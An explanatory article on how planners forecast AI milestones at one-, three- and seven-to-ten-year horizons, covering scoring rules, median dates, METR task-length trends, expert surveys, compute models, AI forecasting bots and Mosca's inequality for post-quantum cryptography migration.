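# Forecasting AI milestones one, three and seven to ten years ahead: how planners use staged timelines and how reliable they are

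## What a staged AI timeline is

A staged timeline is a projection of what to expect from a technology in the short, medium and long term. For artificial intelligence (AI), the stages often lie about one year, three years and seven to ten years ahead. Governments, AI companies and research institutes use these projections to decide what needs action now and what can wait. In a typical timeline, AI systems might pass a certain programming test within a year, answer most customer-service calls within three years and reduce the number of office jobs within ten.

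Each of those expectations is a milestone, an event in the development or use of a technology that an outsider could check. The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast about 2030 has a horizon of ten years if it is made in 2020 and one year if it is made in 2029, and the later forecast would probably be more accurate. Usage varies. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the essayist niplav calls this time the "range" and uses "horizon" for the range at which forecasts do no better than random guessing.

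### Which intervals people use

No official body laid down one, three and seven to ten years. The numbers are a habit, and projects depart from them freely.

A clear example of the design comes from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and build up track records. Its 2022 tournament, *Forecasting Our World in Data*, took 30 statistics from Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, and asked forecasters to predict each one 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The statistics included the largest amount of computation in any AI training run, yearly investment in AI companies and the speed of the fastest supercomputer. Metaculus picked the intervals that most interested its partners and funders. Such choices usually have little theory behind them. Because the question stays fixed while the year changes, a reader can compare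 near and distant forecasts of the same thing.

The forecasters' reasoning about supercomputers also changed with distance, from construction schedules one year ahead to a trend, and what might break it, ten years ahead. For 2023, they discussed Frontier, which then held the record, and Aurora and El Capitan, which might beat it. For 2025, they asked whether Aurora and El Capitan would be running at full capacity. For 2032, they no longer discussed particular machines. They considered whether the exponential trend would hold and whether an invasion of Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and they gave a 20% chance to a machine roughly a thousand times as fast as Frontier.

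Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 for accuracy on the three-year questions. For longer-range questions, it offered $4,000 for good comments. This was sensible, since it would be impractical to wait until 2122 to pay a winner, but it left forecasters with no prize for accuracy on those questions. Metaculus also acknowledged that accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

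Other projects use different time horizons. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed over 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036, to help leaders balance current crises against longer-term priorities. In the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*, participants forecast health, conflict, the economy and the climate one, two and twenty years ahead. niplav counts anything under a year as short-term and one to ten years as mid-range, so three-year and ten-year forecasts fall into the same category.

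The choice of interval can change the answer. Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th among risks over two years and 5th over ten, so a ministry that asked only about the next two years would have found AI far down its list. The rankings reflect respondents' worry and have no record of accuracy.

### Capability, deployment and social change

A good deal of the disagreement about when AI will reach some milestone comes from people using one word for three kinds of event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate them as follows:

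- **Capability:** a system that can do the thing exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the capability, though its broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal change:** the capability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, has asked about all three. Among the sample questions in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), one about capability asks what scores AI models will reach on benchmarks, meaning standardised tests, in 2025, 2027 and 2030. Another asks when self-driving cars will account for 20% of US ride-hailing trips. This is a question about deployment, because the cars already exist and the forecast is about how widely passengers will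 use them. A further question asks what proportion of US electricity will go to AI by 2040. It belongs to the third kind because it concerns a change in the whole economy rather than in one product, but it fits less neatly than the other examples fit theirs, since AI's electricity use reveals little about what people gain or lose from AI.

The length of the gaps between these events is an open question. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. But gaining users is deployment, and the slow part of electrification came after the first factories had bought motors.

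Suppose a computer scientist forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that does most or all human work as well as people do, by 2030. An economist forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045. Both forecasts can come true, because the first is about when a capability will exist and the second is about when society will change. Averaging the two dates would not predict either event. A security agency worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs the first date, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. A labour ministry has more reason to care about the second.

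### Checking a forecast

Resolving a forecast question means deciding what happened, by rules the organisers fixed beforehand. This is easy for a benchmark score but harder for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports LEAP's results, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The forecast question asks whether more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. The vote gives the question a definite answer, although the panellists could be wrong about whether a system meets the definition.

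A single probabilistic forecast is hard to judge by its outcome. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because such events should fail to happen about three times in ten. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

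Calibration alone is a low bar. If a tenth of the milestones on some list arrive on time, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by answering 10% to every question, without knowing anything about any of them. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the likely events from the unlikely ones. For each yes-or-no question, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

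| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model passes a named programming test within one year | 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| A quarter of a country's hospitals use AI to draft patient notes within three years | 60% | Did not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Office employment falls by a tenth within ten years | 20% | Did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

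The average is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average, so this forecaster did fairly well. If the forecaster had given the hospitals 95%, that row would have scored 0.90 and the average would have risen to about 0.32, worse than answering 50% throughout. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The third row can't be scored until ten years have passed, which is the basic problem with judging long-range forecasters.

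Scores depend on how hard the questions are as well as on skill. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster says exactly *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when *p* is 90% but 0.25 when *p* is 50%. Even a skilled forecaster can't improve on that without better information. This mattered in an argument over an early set of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, where the crowd scored 0.207. Critics called a similar figure "near chance". Metaculus replied with a simulation which found that, even if the crowd's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with good forecasting, but 64 questions are too few to establish much more than that.

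Many milestones are quantities rather than yes-or-no events. For these, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, and the continuous ranked probability score in effect averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off in the range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes harsher scores, based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under the plain logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Brier scores from one source therefore can't be compared with logarithmic scores from another, even where the questions overlap.

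### What a median date means

Most published AI timelines reduce to a single year, usually a median, which is the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. A median of 2050 does not mean that the forecaster expects the milestone in that particular year. For a group, the median is commonly the middle member's answer.

In the latest LEAP figures on AGI, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Quoting only 2050 leaves out that range, as well as a condition on the forecast. The dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers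 to two separate questions, but it suggests that these experts would put the chance of AGI having arrived above 50% only some time after 2050.

Forecasters attach other conditions too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it.

In conversation, people tend to leave out even the word "median". Someone who claims a "two-year AGI timeline" may mean the median, the mode (the single most likely year) or, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, the average date across only the cases in which AGI arrives. If there is any chance that AGI never comes, the average across all cases is infinite or undefined.

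The most likely year (the mode) often falls before the median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, with the remaining 45% spread over later decades and "never". The mode is 2028, though the forecaster thinks it 82% likely that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can't arrive before today but can be delayed by decades.

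Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can mislead readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid progress, used its authors' most likely year. Two of them had medians of 2028 and 2031 at the time, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with newer median-based dates, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

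A median date hides how wide the range of a forecast is, and a simple remedy is to publish two dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising one survey of AI experts by saying that automating all tasks or occupations will probably not be feasible by 2048 (a 20% chance) but probably will be by 2103 (80%). The 55-year gap between those dates is awkward to put in a planning document.

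### Four views on using staged timelines

People who accept everything above still disagree about how policy should use a staged timeline. Some would make firm commitments for the coming year and looser preparations for later years. Sarma and colleagues would prepare for a range of possible futures, including early AGI, instead of fitting policy to one date. Those who think AI may soon automate its own development, a possibility the AI Futures Project takes seriously, want to prepare now because a ten-year plan could be obsolete within two or three years. Others expect AI's effects to trail its capabilities by years or decades, and would have policy respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs or rising productivity.

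## How AI milestones are projected

Forecasters have five main ways to estimate when AI milestones will arrive. They extend a measured trend, survey experts, pool the forecasts of a crowd, model the growth of computing power or, most recently, ask an AI system.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation needs only a current value and a measured rate of change. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, its value after *t* days is:

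value = current value × 2^(*t*/*d*)

A quantity that stands at 10 and doubles every six months will reach 40 after one year and 640 after three.

The number AI forecasters most often use in this formula comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. METR calls this the model's "time horizon", though "task length" is harder to confuse with a forecast horizon.

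METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. The AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes a stricter figure for an 80% chance.

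A task length of two hours refers to how long the task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so someone who knew the code would finish faster.

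How fast task length doubles depends on where the trend line starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The leading model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a task length of about five hours. Putting each doubling time into the formula gives very different futures:

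| Doubling time | Growth per year | Task length after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours | 240 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | 25,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last column ranges from six weeks of work to more than twelve years. The method is therefore useful about a year ahead but weak at three years, unless there is independent reason to prefer one doubling time. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast recent pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they could not sustain that growth once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing budget.

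The choice of trend matters even one year ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in mid-January for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was the real one, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Five weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

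The 12-hour figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the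 designs useful.

The trend in task length also depends on which tasks are measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-style task lengths with data from OpenAI and Google about AI use on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-style lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam estimated the benchmark-style lengths from a broader index of AI capability instead of taking them from METR's tests, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap is less surprising, since METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Extending this trend therefore gives a date for a capability on tidy software tasks, but not for deployment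 in an office.

The doubling formula breaks down altogether for test scores expressed as percentages. A model that went from 40% to 80% in a year can't reach 160% the next. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve instead. They rise slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest or faultiest questions remain. The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic:

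score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the date at which the score reaches 50% and *k* sets the steepness. The curve is easier to use with odds, because the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor each year. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold improvement. At that rate, they reach 4:1 (80%) after another year and 16:1 (94%) the year after that.

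Once a test is saturated, extending the curve only predicts more scores near 100%. Equal gains in percentage score also don't represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. A test's maximum score provides the ceiling for an S-shaped (logistic) curve, but task length has no known maximum. METR rejects a logistic fit for task length because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings.

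### Surveying experts

Many milestones, especially those seven to ten years away, have no measured trend to extrapolate. For example, no one has measured a doubling time for the automation of law. Forecasters can still get dates for these milestones from surveys, because surveys only require people's opinions.

Each respondent typically supplies several points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The analyst draws a smooth curve through each person's points and then combines the forecasts. Two common methods are to take the median of the individual 50% dates and to average the respondents' probabilities of arrival by each year. Reports often call both results "the median expert forecast", but they can differ. Suppose three experts have 50% dates of 2032, 2040 and 2090, and put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The median date is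 2040, but the average probability for that year is 45%, so the averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until later.

The wording of a survey question can affect a projected date more than the calculations do. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by logic alone. Part of it may be reasonable, since respondents could think that employers will be slow to hand over whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift the date by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. People often give inconsistent answers depending on whether they are asked for the year in which the chance reaches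 50% or for the chance by a given year.

Response formats have had far larger effects on estimates of small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" with examples such as lightning strikes to guide them.

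The institute's expert panel, LEAP, tries to avoid some of these problems by repeatedly surveying the same people and asking questions whose answers outsiders can check. It began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028, with a new set of questions each month. The initial panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give a range as well as a central estimate and explain their reasoning in writing. These explanations came to 1.7 million words over the first three rounds.

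Economists and AI-industry staff made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, close to what chance would produce. The disagreement was among individuals within each field. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of sales of newly approved medicines in the United States, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

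One LEAP question gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked them to estimate what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match to reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute wrongly reported this expected share of the panel as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

Critics objected to that sentence because a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true, and because a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist sees a 60% chance that the panel will split 90 to 10 in favour of "rapid" and a 40% chance that it will split 10 to 90 against. The chance that "rapid" wins is then 60%, its expected vote share is 58%, and its most likely vote share is 90%. The panellist could reasonably give any of these numbers, depending on how they read the question, and readers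 can't tell from a published average which one each panellist meant.

The institute defended settling the question by a vote, but by early December 2025 it had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not address a separate complaint. Even the "slow" scenario had AI completing about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and there was no option for less progress than that. One author replied that the wording "best match" covered such cases, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

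### Pooling a crowd's forecasts

Unlike surveys, prediction platforms collect forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, people enter a probability or a range of dates and revise it as news comes in, and the site combines their answers into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, because anyone who thought the true chance was higher could expect to profit by buying.

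Prediction markets work best when the answer is months away. A trader who buys a contract about 2036 ties up money for ten years. If a safe account pays 4% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so even a contract certain to pay a dollar should trade below 70 cents unless the market pays interest. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that platforms carry a small selection of general-interest questions and that the detailed rules for resolving them cause trouble.

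An agency with its own question can instead hire superforecasters, which Alexander estimates costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. The forecasters typically make separate forecasts, exchange reasons and revise, and the organiser then takes the median or average. Some organisers also move the result further from 50%. If five people each say 70% based on different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than what each of them had alone. Squaring the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, would raise 70% to 84%. This adjustment would be a mistake if all five had based their forecasts on the same newspaper article.

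Both approaches depend on knowing which forecasters have been right before, which is mostly unknown for long-range AI questions. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that in early 2026 prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s, while the large expert survey put high-level machine intelligence at 2047. The two groups were forecasting different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that the markets had better information.

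### Modelling computing power

Other forecasts start from the resources that go into AI. Their main measure is *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen twelvefold.

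The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, is among the most detailed of these. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In outline, the model works like this:

1. It projects the leading company's computing power and research effort, and from them its effective compute.
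2. The modeller sets the level of effective compute that an Automated Coder would require.
3. As AI speeds up coding and research, algorithms improve faster, which brings that level closer. The August 2026 version also allows for the training run that a company needs before better algorithms show up in a better model.
4. The computer repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions, which gives a spread of dates.

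Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because effective compute is an abstract quantity and nobody knows in advance how much of it is needed to replace an engineer. The modellers therefore need a measurable sign of progress that they can track up to the milestone. They originally used METR's task length, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. First, it is unclear what task length an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite length would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about whether task length will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and this assumption can change the projected date enormously.

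In August 2026 the project therefore added two more anchors, AI companies' revenue and coding speed-up. Revenue is a crude measure, but it reflects what customers will pay for rather than how AI performs on tests. The project prefers coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes engineers at AI companies faster. A factor of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that the speed-up *minus one* grows exponentially.

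A simplified version uses three numbers, for which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave median estimates: a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus 1, so it must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

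The weakest input is the present speed-up. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but employees may well overstate how much their own tools help. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the projected date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. These differences are smaller than those in the task-length table, which is an advantage of the new anchor. But it depends on the five-month doubling time, which is derived partly from the same surveys on the argument that a steady exaggeration would not disguise the rate of growth. That argument is fair as long as the exaggeration has been steady.

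All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the anchors change only the threshold for reaching the milestone. All three use the same model of effective compute to project how quickly progress reaches it.

These models can in principle forecast further ahead than a simple trend extrapolation because they represent what causes progress to speed up or slow down. But their three-year and ten-year results depend heavily on numbers that the modelers estimate by judgement.

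### AI systems as forecasters

The newest method is to use an AI forecaster, which is usually a language model inside a program that breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, produces several forecasts and combines them. In 2026 the best of these systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval between ten professional forecasters and teams of AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still held the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the bots vary widely in quality. In another Metaculus tournament, the Metaculus Cup, people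 and AI systems answer about fifty questions a season, and anyone can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that people took the top two places in the latest completed round and an AI from the company Preseen came third. By November, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was citing the Cup as a contest in which AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

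ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses "dataset" questions, which it generates automatically from series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and "market" questions, which it takes from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions as well, though the difference was not statistically significant. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare scores from different questions.

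Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from databases. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well by repeating the market price. ForecastBench's results give this some support. Of its 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A planner whose question no market covers would have no price to copy. FutureEval's near-tie is harder to dismiss, and it supports the same conclusion as ForecastBench.

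Neither contest measures long-range forecasting skill. FutureEval's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after its developers enter it. Language-model forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a ten-year record. Researchers can't easily create one by testing them on old questions, because the answers may have been in the models' training data.

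Policy questions are also usually conditional, such as whether serious accidents would become rarer if a government required licences for advanced AI. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

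A good conditional forecast may still mislead about a policy's effect. Governments might introduce licences *because* accidents are increasing, and licences and accidents would then rise together even if licensing prevented some of the harm. To isolate the effect, a forecaster has to compare worlds that are alike except for the policy. Ten yes-or-no background conditions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. Checking the answers is harder because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change a single decision and see what follows.

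AI progress may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In one of Alexander's examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts doubt that forecasts of AI progress have this problem.

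## The case for planning by stages

Planners can't avoid forecasting. As fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out, every policy is a claim about the future. If a ministry declines to guess what AI will do by 2035 but keeps training accountants as it did in 2020, it has in effect guessed that AI will barely change accountancy. Supporters of staged timelines prefer to make such guesses openly and to look as far ahead as each decision requires.

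### Lead times

How far ahead planners need to look depends mainly on lead time, the time a policy takes from decision to effect. Guidance has a short lead time. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, directed US agencies to replace the encryption that protects their data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on how to do this about four months later, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

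Budgets and laws are slower. US agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the financial year it covers, so in spring 2027 they will be planning spending for October 2028 to September 2029. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass (Centre for Future Generations, *The closing window for AI governance*). Construction and training can take longer still. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. Building a nuclear power station often takes a decade or more, as does training a school-leaver as a medical specialist.

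A forecast has to reach at least as far ahead as the lead time of the decision it informs. Knowing exactly what AI will do in 2027 would not settle whether to build a power station that opens in 2036. An agency can write guidance without a forecast for 2036 if it can replace that guidance in four months. Lead times are a better reason than habit for using the usual intervals, which are roughly one year for guidance, three for budgets and laws, and seven to ten for infrastructure and education.

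Planners can prepare for a need ten years away without committing all the money now. If the grid may need a new power station in 2036, a government can buy the site and apply for permits now, at a small part of the total cost. It can wait until 2029 or 2030 to decide whether to build, when it will need to forecast only six or seven years ahead.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have worked out the lead-time argument more precisely than anyone else. Much of the internet's security relies on public-key cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve them. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be too hard for quantum computers as well. NIST published the main standards for it in 2024, but organisations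 need years to find and replace all their old cryptography. An attacker can also copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems which must keep data secret for a long time need to migrate especially early. Mosca's 2017 slides, *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, reduce the problem to three quantities:

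- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years the migration will take.
- *z* is the number of years until someone can break the current codes.

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the migration is already late.

The last file that an organisation encrypts the old way, *y* years from now, has to stay secret for another *x* years. If a codebreaking machine arrives before then, anyone who copied the file can read it, even if the organisation has since upgraded its systems. The situation is worse if *y* alone exceeds *z*, the number of years until the machine arrives, because the codes then fail before the replacement is ready.

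Government plans provide real values for *y*. The White House order requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030. The deadline for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is the end of 2031. Moving key establishment first fits the inequality, because *x* matters much less for signatures. An attacker can store an encrypted message now and decrypt it once the machine exists, but generally can't forge a signature before then.

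The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* gives organisations until 2028 to find their vulnerable systems and draft a plan, until 2031 to complete the most urgent work, and until 2035 to finish the migration.

For *z*, there is a yearly survey. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break a standard code. The average chance was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic reading of the answers, which the experts gave in broad bands such as 30–70%. Combining these figures with the two plans gives:

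| Plan | Data must stay secret for | Last vulnerable file must stay secret until | Experts' chance of a codebreaking machine by about then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, most important systems, finished by end of 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | 28–49% |
| US, most important systems, finished by end of 2030 | 10 years | 2040 | 51–70% |
| UK, all systems, finished by 2035 | 5 years | 2040 | 51–70% |

By these figures, even an agency that meets the American deadline will probably have started too late to protect all the data that must stay secret for ten years. The table shows the worst case, though. Data on systems that migrate sooner is safer, and a file is at risk only if an attacker has copied it.

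The survey is a weak source for *z*. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary on the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, notes that the number of respondents has fallen from 37 to 26 in two years and that none of them is based in China. A few people changing their answers could help explain why the upper ten-year figure rose from 34% to 49% in one year. Ivezic still thinks the choice between 28% and 49% hardly matters, because no security chief who saw a 28% chance that the company's firewall would be useless by 2036 would wait until 2035 to act.

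Ivezic and Mosca both run businesses in quantum security, but the argument is sound without their authority. A planner with ten-year secrets and a 2030 deadline only needs to know whether it is safe to assume that a code-breaking quantum computer won't arrive before 2040, and even a poor forecast of the arrival date can be enough to answer that.

### What happened in December 2026

The plans soon faced an unexpected test when, on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged those responsible for national security systems to speed up their migration at once. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* attributes the call to recent advances in mathematics and cryptography, which the agency did not describe. Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that British and Australian agencies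 also called for faster migration.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

This was a forecasting failure. Mosca and Piani's survey covered only quantum computers, so its estimate of *z* left out the possibility that AI would find a flaw in the mathematics. The dates in the White House order looked too late less than six months after the president signed it.

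But the episode is also good evidence for starting early. NIST began its search for post-quantum standards in 2016, when a codebreaking quantum computer was a distant prospect, and published the first ones eight years later. The newly found weaknesses don't affect those standards. Because NIST had acted on a long-range forecast, a replacement was ready when a different threat appeared. Organisations that had already listed their vulnerable systems could start replacing them, while the rest would have to hurry through both steps. Mosca warned in 2017 that rushing a migration is expensive and disruptive and creates new vulnerabilities.

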